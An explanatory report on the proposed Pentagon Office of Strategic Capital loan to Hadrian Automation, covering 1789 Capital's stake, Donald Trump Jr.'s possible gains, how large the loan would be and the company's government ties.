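# Donald Trump Jr.'s 1789 Capital and the proposed Pentagon loan to Hadrian Automation

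## What are Hadrian, 1789 Capital and the Pentagon's lending office?

In November 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the US Department of Defense was considering a $15 billion loan to Hadrian Automation, a California startup that makes military and aerospace parts in highly automated factories. One of Hadrian's investors is 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, is a partner. The loan would be among the largest in US government history, according to *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026). A Pentagon spokesperson disputed the $15 billion figure and said the talks were in their "early stages", according to *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm* (Kimmins, 2026). By early December the Pentagon had not announced a loan.

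The loan would come from the Office of Strategic Capital (OSC), a Pentagon office that lends to companies whose products officials consider important to national security. The Trump administration also calls the Defense Department the Department of War, a name that appears in many of the official documents.

### Hadrian

Chris Power, Hadrian's chief executive, founded the company in 2020, according to The Robot Report's *Hadrian raises $1.37B to accelerate U.S. defense, aerospace manufacturing* (2026), though The Next Web (2026) gives the year as 2021. It is based in Torrance, near Los Angeles. Hadrian started by making precision components, which must match a design to within very small tolerances, and has been moving towards complete products since 2025.

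Hadrian's case for doing this better than older suppliers rests on software called Opus. *The Future of American Production*, a page on Hadrian's website, describes a system that takes in existing part designs, including old ones, and automates the part's manufacture and inspection. Axios' *Hadrian raises $1.37B amid surging defense-production demand* (2026) reports that the robots and AI supplement a skilled human workforce. Hadrian says that with Opus it can train a new technician in 30 days or less. That matters to its pitch because skilled factory workers are scarce, and a supplier that had to wait years for each machinist could not grow quickly.

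The other half of Hadrian's pitch is keeping expensive machines busy. The company says its equipment runs 75 to 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% in traditional aerospace manufacturing, according to 256 Today's *Inside Hadrian’s $2.4 billion Factory 4*. If the comparison holds, each Hadrian machine works at least two and a half times as many hours as a conventional supplier's.

Customers can order parts from Hadrian or reserve a "cell", a group of machines dedicated to their work, either in a Hadrian building or on their own premises. Hadrian already runs one cell inside a Lockheed Martin missile plant. Its most ambitious offer is "factories-as-a-service", introduced in July 2025, in which the customer in effect pays to use production capacity that Hadrian sets up and runs. Defense companies use the service to expand production quickly when demand for parts and assemblies rises,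 according to Washington Technology's *Hadrian fetches $1.37B to add more automation-intensive factories* (2026).

Hadrian needs a lot of money early because it must pay for buildings and machines before they bring in revenue. Investors put in $1.37 billion in August 2026, valuing the company at $7.87 billion. The proposed Pentagon loan would pay for about a dozen more factories.

Hadrian now has four sites in California, Arizona and Alabama, with just under 3 million square feet between them. The Torrance factory covers 100,000 square feet, and Sourcery's *Hadrian Raises $260M Series C* gives a figure of 270,000 for the one in Mesa, Arizona. More than three quarters of the total, some 2.2 million square feet, is in a single plant in Cherokee, Alabama, a former railcar works that Hadrian opened on 20 March 2026 to make components for Virginia-class and Columbia-class submarines. The U.S.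 Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) lists $900 million in Navy funding for the project and $1.5 billion in private capital. Business Alabama's *Hadrian opens new Navy submarine facility in the Shoals* gives an estimate of 18 to 24 months from the start of the project to full-rate production. Floor area is therefore a poor guide to how much Hadrian has shown it can produce, and Faturechi and Davis describe its track record as "largely untested".

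### 1789 Capital

Venture capital firms pool money from wealthy people and institutions to buy shares in private companies that they expect to grow. 1789 Capital, in Palm Beach, Florida, began as a small firm of this kind with a political slant. Omeed Malik, a former Bank of America executive, and Christopher Buskirk, who ran the conservative website American Greatness, founded it. The Republican donor Rebekah Mercer backed it financially. F4 Fund, an investor directory, dates the firm's start to October 2022, while House investigators say 2023. Fortune (2023) called the firm "newly launched" in October 2023, when 1789 put $15 million into a media company that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson had co-founded. At the time, Malik presented 1789 as an "anti-woke" investment firm.

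1789 now describes its aims differently, saying in the statement Kimmins quotes that it looks for US businesses that are "rebuilding domestic industrial capacity" and making the country less reliant on Chinese suppliers for essential goods. It tends to invest in companies that are already well along in their growth. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a partner, spoke of a limited window before such companies go public or find a buyer, and said "we want to own them right before they inflect", ION Analytics reported. The Pentagon's lending office looks for much the same kind of company, so some overlap between 1789's holdings and the office's borrowers is to be expected even if nobody uses their influence. That doesn't establish how much overlap there is or how it came about in particular cases.

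Trump Jr. became a partner on 9 November 2024, four days after his father won the presidential election, according to a letter to the firm from the Maryland congressman Jamie Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. The firm said Trump Jr. would help with finding investments, raising capital and strategy. He has called the timing a coincidence and says he had already worked with Malik for years, according to NPR's *Democrats probe whether Trump Jr.-aligned businesses benefit from government access* (2026).

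House investigators say that 1789 then grew from about $150 million in assets under management to $3 billion. This measure covers the money and holdings a firm manages for its investors, so it rises when clients invest more or when existing holdings gain value. Raskin uses these figures to accuse the firm of profiting from political influence. Bill Burck, 1789's lawyer, told NPR that the congressman's account contains basic factual errors.

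Other reports support the claim of rapid growth. A Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025) found that the firm had passed $1 billion by September 2025. Fox Business' *Patriotic Trump Jr.-backed firm sees assets soar, rolls out real estate fund* reports that the main fund grew from $200 million to $2 billion during 2025, and that a new real estate fund took in another $1 billion within a few months. If the $3 billion counts both funds, about a third of it has gone into property, where Pentagon loans and contracts are not an obvious explanation, though the main fund still grew tenfold in a single year.

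### The Office of Strategic Capital

The Pentagon set up OSC on 1 December 2022, under President Biden, to address a gap in private finance. A company with a promising technology relevant to the military may find investors for its laboratory work and customers for its finished product, but still struggle to pay for the factory to make it. Venture capital is an expensive way to pay for factories because the company has to give up shares. *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan* (Dewey, 2026) describes OSC's approach as offering cheap government loans in the hope that private money and large orders will follow.

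At first the office could not lend. Its first director, Jason Rathje, said that 118 other government offices had the legal power to run a credit program but the Defense Department did not, Breaking Defense reported. In December 2023, Congress gave the department that power for technologies with both civilian and military uses, along with $984 million for equipment loans of $10 million to $150 million each. More than 200 companies applied for a total of $8.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026).

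The budget law of July 2025 expanded OSC's capacity, allowing it to support up to $100 billion in financing for a list of covered technologies, including advanced manufacturing, and up to another $100 billion for critical minerals and related industries. The office's current director, David Lorch, has put the total at "over $210 billion" and said that OSC now concentrates on loans of $1 billion to $5 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*.

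Congress appropriated $1.5 billion, not the full $200 billion, with $1 billion for the covered technologies and $500 million for minerals. Under federal credit rules, an agency draws on its appropriation only for a loan's estimated lifetime cost to the government, which officials calculate from interest, repayments and likely defaults. If they expect to lose one cent on each dollar lent, $1 billion supports $100 billion in loans, but if they expect to lose ten cents, it supports only $10 billion. The Pentagon can therefore reach the $200 billion ceiling only by lending to very safe borrowers, and the amount it can lend depends heavily on how risky officials judge each company to be.

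Lending has been far below the ceiling. OSC announced its first direct loan in August 2025. By late May 2026 it had provided $1.25 billion in direct and conditional financing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026). A $15 billion loan to Hadrian would be twelve times that. The pace has since picked up, and in October the office announced its largest commitment so far, up to $1.5 billion for the chip-materials company Wolfspeed.

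### Loans, contracts, grants and shares

News stories about federal money for startups often don't distinguish between several kinds of payment. If the government provides $100 million to a startup and the company fails, who bears the loss depends on the kind of payment.

Under a contract, the government pays the $100 million as a customer and receives submarine parts, with no stake in what the company is later worth. With a grant, the company keeps the money as long as it spends it on the agreed purpose. With a loan, the company must repay the $100 million with interest. The government gets no more than that if the company becomes hugely valuable, but if the company collapses, lenders generally have a claim on what is left before shareholders do. With equity, the government would own shares in the company, gain if their value rose and quite possibly lose everything if the company failed.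 For the existing owners, one clear advantage of a loan over selling new shares is that they keep the same percentage of the company while it gets more money to grow.

OSC's deals can combine these forms. The Wolfspeed loan would come with warrants for up to 7.5% of the company (Dina 2026, *Wolfspeed loan*). A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, so it gives a lender some of the gain if the borrower does well. The package for Vulcan Elements, a rare-earth magnet maker that 1789 Capital also backs, included a $620 million Pentagon loan, with warrants for the Pentagon, and a $50 million Commerce Department grant, for which the department received $50 million of equity. As of May 2026, Congress was still considering whether to let OSC take equity positions outright.

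An announced loan may not have been paid out yet. OSC usually begins with a conditional commitment, a formal statement that it will lend only if the borrower meets certain conditions. Wolfspeed, for example, received a commitment letter for up to $1.5 billion of 30-year financing, according to Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed receives conditional $1.5bn loan commitment from US Department of War*. No commitment to Hadrian, even a conditional one, has been announced.

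### Timeline

- 9 November 2024: 1789 Capital names Donald Trump Jr. a partner, four days after the presidential election.
- July 2025: 1789 makes its first investment in Hadrian. In the same month the new budget law raises OSC's lending ceiling to about $200 billion.
- November 2025: Vulcan Elements announces its $620 million Pentagon loan on the 3rd. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) dates OSC's own announcement to the 21st.
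- 20 March 2026: Hadrian opens its submarine-parts factory in Alabama, with $900 million from the Navy.
- 28 May 2026: ProPublica reports that a White House aide intervened to secure the Vulcan loan. Spokespeople for Trump Jr. and 1789 deny that either had any part in it.
- August 2026: Hadrian announces its $1.37 billion funding round, with 1789 among the investors. On the 26th Raskin demands records from 1789.
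- 20 to 24 November 2026: The Pentagon's inspector general opens an audit of how the department makes awards, including loans. Raskin asks Hadrian and three other companies for records on the 23rd, and ProPublica publishes its report on the proposed $15 billion loan the next day.
- Early December 2026: The Pentagon has announced neither a loan to Hadrian nor a conditional commitment.

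## What loan is the Pentagon weighing, and what is in dispute?

Nearly everything known about the proposed loan comes from an article by Faturechi and Davis that ProPublica published on 24 November 2026. They cite interviews and Pentagon records for their central claim, that the department is considering lending Hadrian $15 billion. Their account of what the money would buy comes from Pentagon documents, and much of the criticism comes from former Defense Department officials. The Pentagon acknowledges the talks but disputes the amount. Hadrian reportedly objects that the loan was meant for a group of manufacturers.

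### What the money would buy

The documents describe a dozen "automated factories" that Hadrian would build with other defense companies, and perhaps some commercial manufacturers, to supply the military with more munitions, drones and other equipment. Hadrian has four sites today and would have sixteen if it ran all the new ones itself. Dewey adds submarine components to the list without giving a source, but the detail is plausible because Hadrian already makes such parts in Alabama.

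Split evenly, $15 billion comes to $1.25 billion per factory. The Alabama plant has nearly twice as much, with $2.4 billion in Navy money and private capital. The new factories would therefore have to be smaller or cheaper than that one, or Hadrian and its partners would have to add their own money. The published accounts give no locations, floor areas or opening dates that would help show which is more likely.

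The US military is severely short of some munitions because of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Faturechi and Davis write that it is unclear whether Hadrian's factories are meant to address those shortages. The factories would not do so quickly, since one begun in early 2027 would reach full output between mid-2028 and early 2029 if it took the 18 to 24 months estimated for the Alabama plant. Pentagon staff also questioned whether Hadrian could expand and hire fast enough.

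One Pentagon document says the weapons factories could shift to commercial work, according to Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup could ink massive $15 billion Pentagon* (2026). That possibility matters legally because Congress barred OSC from financing projects with only military uses.

### How large $15 billion would be

A $15 billion loan to Hadrian would be about 1.9 times the company's value, which investors put at $7.87 billion in August. It would also be ten times OSC's largest announced deal, a conditional commitment of up to $1.5 billion to Wolfspeed. Faturechi and Davis make both comparisons, and both are correct.

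The Pentagon disputes the amount, so the last column of the table below shows how the comparisons would change if the loan were $5 billion. That is the top of the range that OSC's director, David Lorch, has given for the office's loans, but nobody has reported it as the figure for Hadrian. The table also includes the commitment to Performance Drone Works, a drone company, described in the Department of War's *The Office of Strategic Capital Signs $820 Million Conditional Loan Commitment*.

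| Compared with | Amount | A $15 billion loan would be | A $5 billion loan would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadrian's valuation, August 2026 | $7.87 billion | 1.9 times as large | 0.6 times as large |
| New money Hadrian raised in August 2026 | $1.37 billion | 10.9 times | 3.6 times |
| OSC commitment to Wolfspeed | up to $1.5 billion | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| OSC commitment to Performance Drone Works | up to $820 million | 18.3 times | 6.1 times |
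| OSC loan to Vulcan Elements | $620 million | 24.2 times | 8.1 times |

Even at a third of the reported size, the loan would be by far the largest OSC has announced. But it would exceed Hadrian's own value only if it were more than $7.87 billion.

That valuation is also unstable. It was $1.6 billion in January, The Next Web reported, and a $15 billion loan would have been more than nine times that. A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn eventually, but the company has to repay a loan from what it actually earns. The ratio of 1.9 therefore shows how much the loan would enlarge Hadrian but gives little indication of whether Hadrian could repay it.

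The article's broadest claim is that the loan would rank among the largest in US government history, but there have been much larger ones. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, offered the insurer AIG a credit line of up to $85 billion during the financial crisis in September 2008. That was an emergency rescue of a company whose collapse threatened other financial firms, whereas Hadrian's loan would pay for new factories.

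A closer comparison is the $17.5 billion that the Department of Energy conditionally committed in June 2026 for the slowest-to-make reactor components in nuclear plants using a Westinghouse design. The total exceeds Hadrian's proposed loan, but the department would divide it into as many as five loans, each for two reactors. Five equal loans would be $3.5 billion each, less than a quarter of what Hadrian might receive. A $15 billion loan to one company can therefore fairly be called "among the largest", though it would not be the largest. That description would be much harder to defend for a $5 billion loan.

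### The Pentagon's reply on the amount

A Pentagon spokesperson told ProPublica that the loan talks were in their early stages and that the deal was not for $15 billion. The spokesperson also said the size under discussion was not extraordinary, because the department had agreed to multibillion-dollar deals with other companies that it had not yet announced. Kimmins also reported these statements.

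The spokesperson does not appear to have offered another figure, so the denial is compatible with a loan of $14 billion or of $2 billion. The claim that the size is not extraordinary suggests a smaller number, since $15 billion would be three times the top of the range Lorch described. ProPublica and the Pentagon could also both be right, if ProPublica was describing a planning document in which officials wrote $15 billion and the talks later moved to a different sum.

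The unannounced deals could change the comparison with Wolfspeed. If OSC has already agreed to lend another company $6 billion, for example, a $15 billion loan to Hadrian would be two and a half times the office's previous largest loan, rather than ten times. But "multibillion-dollar" could mean anything from $2 billion up, and the spokesperson apparently named neither the companies nor the amounts. Outsiders cannot check whether these deals make Hadrian's loan ordinary until the Pentagon announces them.

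It is also unclear whether $15 billion is a fixed sum or a ceiling. Faturechi and Davis give the figure as $15 billion, while *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo.Net that summarizes their reporting, gives it as "as much as $15 billion". OSC's announcements for Wolfspeed and Performance Drone Works both used "up to". If a Hadrian deal followed that pattern, the company might borrow less than $15 billion.

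### Who proposed the loan

Raw Story reported that, according to a White House official, Hadrian approached the Pentagon with the proposal. That would be the usual way for a company to seek a loan from OSC. The statement matters because ProPublica had reported that a White House aide intervened to secure the loan to Vulcan Elements, which 1789 also backs.

The official's account comes from inside the administration whose conduct is in question, and no published document supports it so far. It covers only how the talks began. Hadrian could have made the first approach and still had help from someone in government later. The Pentagon, 1789 and Trump Jr.'s lawyer deny that political connections or lobbying by the firm played a part.

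The Pentagon's loan documents mention Hadrian's August funding round, according to *Pentagon Weighs a $15 BILLION Loan to Trump Family Company* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that draws mostly on other outlets' reporting. If so, officials were still writing or revising at least some of the documents in August or later, after 1789 had put more money into the company. The talks could have started earlier.

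### Hadrian's claim about a consortium

Hadrian did not respond to ProPublica before its article appeared, but within a few days other outlets were attributing a reply to the company. Faisal (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian*, reported that Hadrian said ProPublica's article had mischaracterized the talks and that the proposed loan "contemplated a consortium of manufacturers across the American industrial base" instead of a single company. Paktechstan, a Pakistani technology news site, published Faisal's report on 27 November. A day later, The Intellectualist (2026), in *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup Could Get $15 Billion Loan*, reported more loosely that the company says the discussions concern a broader industrial partnership.

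Neither article says when or to whom Hadrian made the statement. Faisal's is the earliest known version. The two articles may share a source, so the second does little to confirm the first. Hadrian's original text has not been found, and until it is, the claim is best treated as something the company reportedly said.

The reply differs less from ProPublica's article than the word "mischaracterized" suggests. Faturechi and Davis had already reported that other companies would be partners in the factories, but they don't specify who would take on the debt. If Hadrian borrowed the full $15 billion and brought in other manufacturers as suppliers or tenants, it alone would owe the money, and the comparisons of the loan with its valuation would still be valid. If Hadrian and two other companies each borrowed $5 billion, Hadrian's debt would be a third as large, and its failure would not by itself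 stop the other two from repaying theirs.

Existing federal deals include both arrangements. Performance Drone Works is the only named recipient of its $820 million commitment, but the Department of War says the project should supply components to multiple manufacturers, so a loan to one company can still serve a whole industry. In the nuclear program, according to the Department of Energy, Westinghouse and a partner company would jointly own each project, and each project would have a separate loan. Hadrian's objection is serious if it has an arrangement like the nuclear program's in mind, but if it means one like the Performance Drone Works deal, ProPublica's description of a loan to Hadrian is accurate.

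Hadrian already runs production capacity for other defense companies through its factories-as-a-service offer, which makes the word "partner" in the Pentagon documents harder to interpret. Some of the partners could be such customers, who would use the factories without owning them or owing anything on the loan. A list of the borrowers and the amount each would owe would show which partners share the debt.

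### What would have to happen next

The decision is up to OSC, and its director, Lorch, would have to approve the loan, according to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation*. It is unclear whether a loan this large would also need approval from someone more senior.

Before lending any money, OSC would have to settle the amount, the borrower and the terms, and officials would have to estimate the loan's lifetime cost. OSC would then normally announce a conditional commitment, and Hadrian could still fail to meet the conditions.

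A common condition is that private money must accompany the loan, which gives the borrower's owners something to lose if the project fails. For each nuclear project, Westinghouse and its partner must each commit $500 million before they can use any of the government's loan. Other investors have also committed capital alongside OSC's loan to Performance Drone Works. It is not yet public whether the Pentagon would ask the same of Hadrian, or of investors such as 1789. The interest rate, the repayment period and any warrants are not public either.

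An administration official called the proposal "extremely early stage", according to Faisal, who does not name the official or say where the remark first appeared. The description matches what the Pentagon told ProPublica. But by November the talks had gone far enough that staff had put their concerns about Hadrian in writing.

By early December, neither the Pentagon nor Hadrian had announced an agreement or said that the talks were over. The trade publication Defense One had reprinted the ProPublica article on 30 November as *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan*.

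Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. A former official familiar with OSC warned that so large a loan could damage the office's credibility with the new Congress, Raw Story reported. Signing before then would not avoid that risk, because the new majority could still examine the deal.

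## Who owns Hadrian, and how could Donald Trump Jr. gain?

Hadrian is a private company, so it doesn't have to publish a list of its shareholders. Its funding announcements name many of the investors but leave out how much each one bought. 1789 Capital took part in Hadrian's three most recent financings but led none of them.

### The funding rounds

| Announced | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | 1789's part |
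|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 (Series C) | $260 million | Undisclosed | Founders Fund, Lux Capital | New investor |
| 9 January 2026 (no series letter) | Undisclosed | $1.6 billion | Accounts advised by T. Rowe Price | Participant |
| 6 August 2026 (Series D) | $1.37 billion | $7.87 billion | WCM, Washington Harbour Partners, Valor Equity Partners, 137 Ventures, Baillie Gifford, JPMorganChase | "Major participation" |

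Hadrian raised private money well before 1789 invested. It raised $117 million in a Series B round in February 2024, nine months before the presidential election, according to Cooley (2025), a law firm that advised it. When Hadrian (2025) announced its Series C, it described both lead investors as existing shareholders and did not mention 1789. bdtechtube's *Hadrian raises $260M to build out automated factories for space and defense* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch report, and NPR both say that 1789 joined that round. NPR also dates 1789's first investment in Hadrian to July 2025.

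Most reports count only two investments by 1789, one in 2025 and one in August 2026. But the January announcement from Hadrian (2026) also names 1789 as an investor. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the January deal extended the Series C. Hadrian called it "expanded capital" and gave it no letter, and the next round was the Series D. Some of the money may also have reached Hadrian before the end of 2025. *Hadrian Partners With T. Rowe Price to Accelerate the Reindustrialization of America* (2026), from Hadrian's law firm Cooley, lists the deal separately from the Series C. 1789 therefore took part in three announced financings but only two lettered rounds.

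The January deal is the only one of 1789's early purchases with a known valuation. By August, Hadrian's valuation was $7.87 billion, 4.9 times as high. If that figure includes the new investors' cash, as such figures usually do, Hadrian was worth $6.5 billion without it, about four times the January valuation. Shares that 1789 bought in January had therefore roughly quadrupled on paper by August, before anyone had announced a Pentagon loan. Hadrian had opened its Navy-funded plant in the meantime, which gave investors one reason to pay more. It is not known whether any of them also expected a loan.

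### The other shareholders

The Series D had sixteen named investors, according to WSGR, the law firm that advised Hadrian on the round. JPMorganChase invested through its Security and Resiliency Initiative, which Washington Technology describes as a $1.5 trillion funding program. Besides the co-leads and 1789, the buyers included funds managed by Apollo, accounts advised by T. Rowe Price, Morgan Stanley Wealth Management and CapitalG. Several venture capital firms that were existing investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Lux, bought more shares. Some of Hadrian's factory workers also have a stake through an equity program that the new money will expand, according to GovCon Wire's *Hadrian Secures $1.4B in Series D Funding Round*.

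This list is decent evidence that Hadrian's appeal does not depend on the president's son. Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Lux invested before 1789 did. Large investors normally examine a company's accounts and customers before they buy. Several of the firms that co-led the August round do not appear in the earlier announcements, which suggests they had no existing stake to protect by agreeing to a high price.

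It is much weaker evidence that Hadrian could repay $15 billion. A venture investor who puts $10 million into each of ten startups can lose everything on nine of them and still double its money if the tenth returns twentyfold. A lender can't make up for losses that way, because it earns only interest on the loans that are repaid. An investor could therefore sensibly buy Hadrian shares while thinking the company will probably fail, but a lender would usually have reason to refuse a loan on those odds.

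The investors' confidence is also partly tied to politics. Hadrian sells to the military, so anyone valuing it has to guess how much the government will buy. If some investors paid more because they thought Hadrian was well connected, the price they paid would reflect its expected access to government as well as its manufacturing.

### What 1789 and Trump Jr. have not disclosed

A 1789 spokesperson told Faturechi and Davis that the firm holds a "minority stake", which could be anything below half of the company. The new shares sold in the August round came to about 17% of the company, if the valuation includes the new money. 1789 split them with at least fifteen other investors, so it bought less than that in the round.

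We can guess 1789's total stake from its usual deal size. Reuters' *Trump-linked venture fund 1789 Capital tops US$1 billion in assets* (2025) cited two people with knowledge of the firm who said it typically invested between $5 million and $50 million in a company. If it put the same amount into each of the three financings, and Hadrian was already worth $1.6 billion in July 2025, 1789 would now own about 0.6% of Hadrian at $5 million per financing, or a little under 6% at $50 million. The real figure could easily be higher, because 1789 has grown a great deal since Reuters reported that range and Hadrian called 1789's part in August "major". If Hadrian's valuation was lower in July 2025, the same money would also have bought more of the company.

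It is also unclear which of 1789's funds holds the shares. In July 2025 the firm managed $861 million through 16 pools of money, including a main fund and vehicles with names such as Matrix, Odyssey and Patriot, according to AUM13F's *1789 Capital Management LLC*, a summary of regulatory filings. Which fund it is matters because fees and partners' shares of the profits can differ between funds.

Trump Jr.'s share of those profits is undisclosed, as is any money he has put into the funds. US rules require an investment firm to report certain legal judgments against its senior people but not how it divides its profits among them. 1789's first full filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, therefore describes a New York court order against "DTJ" that he was then appealing, as Law Street Media's *1789 Capital Raises $861 Million for MAGA Investments* reported.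 Even a published list of the firm's owners would not establish his share, since firms often divide each fund's profits under a separate agreement.

In August, Raskin asked 1789 for all records of its decision to hire Trump Jr., which might well have shown his pay. The firm did not provide them, according to CBS News' *Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm rejects House Democrat's accusations* (2026).

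Reuters found in 2025 that Trump Jr. was an adviser to the betting site Polymarket and a board member at the online pharmacy BlinkRx, both of which 1789 backs. It did not report a similar role at Hadrian, so the known way he could profit from Hadrian is through 1789.

### How a venture capital partner earns money

The firm that manages a venture fund earns money mainly from a management fee and carried interest. The fee, often about 2% of the fund each year, pays for salaries and offices, and the firm collects it whether or not the investments do well. Carried interest is a share of the fund's profits, often about 20%, which the firm usually receives only after the outside investors get back the money they put in.

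1789 charges both a percentage of the assets it manages and performance-based fees, according to FINTRX's *1789 Capital Management*, a profile in a database of investment advisers. The profile doesn't give the rates, so 1789 may not charge the 2% and 20% that are common in the industry.

How much a single success is worth to the partners depends partly on how carried interest is calculated. If a fund pools all its investments, $100 million of losses elsewhere could cancel a $100 million gain on Hadrian, and the partners would get nothing extra. That seems unlikely for 1789's main fund at the moment, because it had returned roughly 200% by the end of June 2026, according to a New York Times figure that Raskin cites. If Hadrian's shares are in that fund, further gains on them would probably add to the partners' carried interest straight away, at least on paper. If they are in a vehicle that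 holds only Hadrian, losses on 1789's other companies would normally make no difference.

Partners often also invest some of their own money alongside their clients' money. A partner who supplied 1% of the money behind a stake would receive about 1% of the gain on it, plus any carried interest.

A partner can profit this way without having worked on the investment. Trump Jr. could therefore still profit from the loan even if the denials from 1789 and his lawyer in *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* are true, provided his agreement with 1789 gives him a share of the gains on Hadrian.

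### An illustrative calculation

Suppose 1789 owns 5% of Hadrian, and Hadrian doubles in value from $7.87 billion to $15.74 billion without selling new shares. That stake would rise from about $394 million to $787 million, a gain of about $394 million. Carried interest of 20% on that gain would be about $79 million, and the outside investors would keep the remaining $315 million.

The partners would share the $79 million. 1789 Capital's *Team* page lists nine founders and partners, including Trump Jr. An equal split would give each $8.7 million, but founders often take more than partners who join later, and some of the nine may get nothing from this investment. The table shows how much the result depends on the size of the stake. All its figures are illustrative.

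| 1789's stake | Gain if Hadrian's value doubles | Carried interest at 20% | One-ninth of the carried interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $39 million | $8 million | $0.9 million |
| 1% | $79 million | $16 million | $1.7 million |
| 5% | $394 million | $79 million | $8.7 million |

A 5% stake is near the top of the range that 1789's usual deal size suggests, so the bottom row is closer to a high estimate than a middle one. The gain could also increase 1789's management fee. If the fee were 2% a year of the current value of its holdings, a $394 million gain would add nearly $8 million a year. But many funds base the fee on the money that clients originally committed, in which case the gain would not change it.

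These are also paper gains. Partners at 1789 would normally receive carried interest only after the firm sold its Hadrian shares, for example when another company bought Hadrian or after it listed on a stock exchange.

### How a loan can make shares more valuable

Borrowing $15 billion would add equally to Hadrian's cash and its debt, so its shareholders would be no richer at first in accounting terms. They would gain if the new factories earned more than the loan cost. If the factories earned 10% a year and the interest rate was 5%, for example, $750 million a year would be left over for repaying the loan and, eventually, for shareholders. Hadrian's actual rate isn't public.

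The loan would also spare shareholders from giving up most of the company. If Hadrian instead raised $15 billion by selling shares at its August valuation, the existing owners would keep about 34% of it, and a 5% stake would shrink to 1.7%. With a loan, the stake would stay at 5%. If the Pentagon also received and used warrants for 7.5% of Hadrian, the most it could get in the Wolfspeed deal, the stake would fall to about 4.6%.

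Shares can gain even from a project that is a bad bet overall. Suppose the Pentagon can recover its $15 billion loan only from the new factories, which have an equal chance of turning out to be worth $25 billion or $5 billion. On average they are worth $15 billion, the same as they cost. If they succeed, the shareholders keep the $10 billion left after repaying the loan, and if they fail, the shareholders lose nothing on them. Ignoring interest, the shareholders gain $5 billion on average and the Pentagon loses the same amount.

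A private lender would try to cover that risk by charging a higher interest rate or requiring more collateral. So how much of Hadrian's gain would come at the public's expense depends mainly on whether the Pentagon did the same.

The price of Hadrian's shares might rise long before a factory opened. A Pentagon commitment could persuade investors that Hadrian would build its factories and that the military wanted their products. Vulcan Elements' reported valuation rose from about $200 million to $2 billion in less than a year, a period that included its Pentagon loan. If Hadrian's valuation rose similarly, 1789 could sell some of its shares to new investors and pay its partners carried interest before Hadrian had repaid any of its debt.

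### Who would lose if Hadrian failed

Suppose Hadrian borrowed the full $15 billion and then collapsed, and its buildings and machines sold for $6 billion. If the Pentagon had the first claim on all of them, it would recover $6 billion, taxpayers would lose $9 billion, and shareholders would get nothing. The Pentagon might recover less, because Hadrian already has a loan facility for factory expansion, which Morgan Stanley arranged in 2025, and the lenders may have an earlier claim on some of the equipment.

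Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Hadrian had raised nearly $500 million by July 2025, according to bdtechtube, and the August round brought the known total to almost $1.9 billion, not counting the undisclosed sum from January. A $15 billion loan would be about eight times that total. Investors could lose a good deal, but the government would have far more money at risk.

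Shareholders' losses would depend partly on which company took out the loan. If Hadrian itself did, a failed expansion could also destroy its existing business, and shareholders could lose the whole $7.87 billion at which investors valued the company in August. If a separate company borrowed the money to build the factories, and Hadrian did not guarantee the debt, shareholders might lose only what Hadrian had put into that project.

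Within 1789, most of the loss would fall on the clients whose money bought the shares. The partners would lose any money of their own they had invested and any carried interest they had hoped for from Hadrian. A loss might also reduce their carried interest from other companies in the same fund. But they would not normally have to repay management fees, and would owe the Pentagon nothing unless they had personally guaranteed the loan.

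## What political and government ties does Hadrian have?

Hadrian is linked to Donald Trump Jr. through 1789 Capital, and to the government through its chief executive's political donations and two military contracts. The official who would approve its loan once worked at an investment firm founded by the Pentagon's second-in-command, though neither man has a publicly known link to Hadrian.

### Chris Power's donations

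Raw Story, citing campaign filings, reported that Power gave nearly half a million dollars to Republican groups in July 2026. Erfan, who also takes the figure from ProPublica, writes that Power "became a major Republican donor" that month. That phrase suggests he had not given this much before, though he may have made smaller gifts. Neither account names the groups or breaks down the total by date.

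It matters which groups received the money. One person could give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000 for the 2026 primary and general elections combined, so most of the money probably went elsewhere. National party committees can accept much more, and super PACs, which campaign independently of candidates, can accept any amount. Giving to a super PAC that supports the president would be a fairly direct way to seek favor with his administration. Giving to a committee that helps elect Republican senators would be less direct, because senators don't decide who gets a Pentagon loan.

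Federal law bars companies with government contracts from giving to federal candidates and parties, but their executives may give their own money. AI-related defense contractors "have been generous in their financial contributions to elected officials", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

It is not known whether Hadrian was already discussing the loan in July. If it was, Power gave the money while his company was seeking billions from the administration. Otherwise, the gifts look more like ordinary campaign giving a few months before the midterm elections.

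### The Navy and Army contracts

Hadrian's two awards became public within four days of each other in March 2026.

| | Army | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 17 March 2026 | 20 March 2026 |
| Amount | $39.2 million at first, $80 million in total | Up to $900 million |
| Purpose | A plant at Red River Army Depot in Texas for weapon components, including small-drone parts | Three factories for submarine and other naval parts |
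| Form | Firm-fixed-price contract | Contract structured as a public-private partnership |
| Competition | Open online solicitation, one bid | Unclear |

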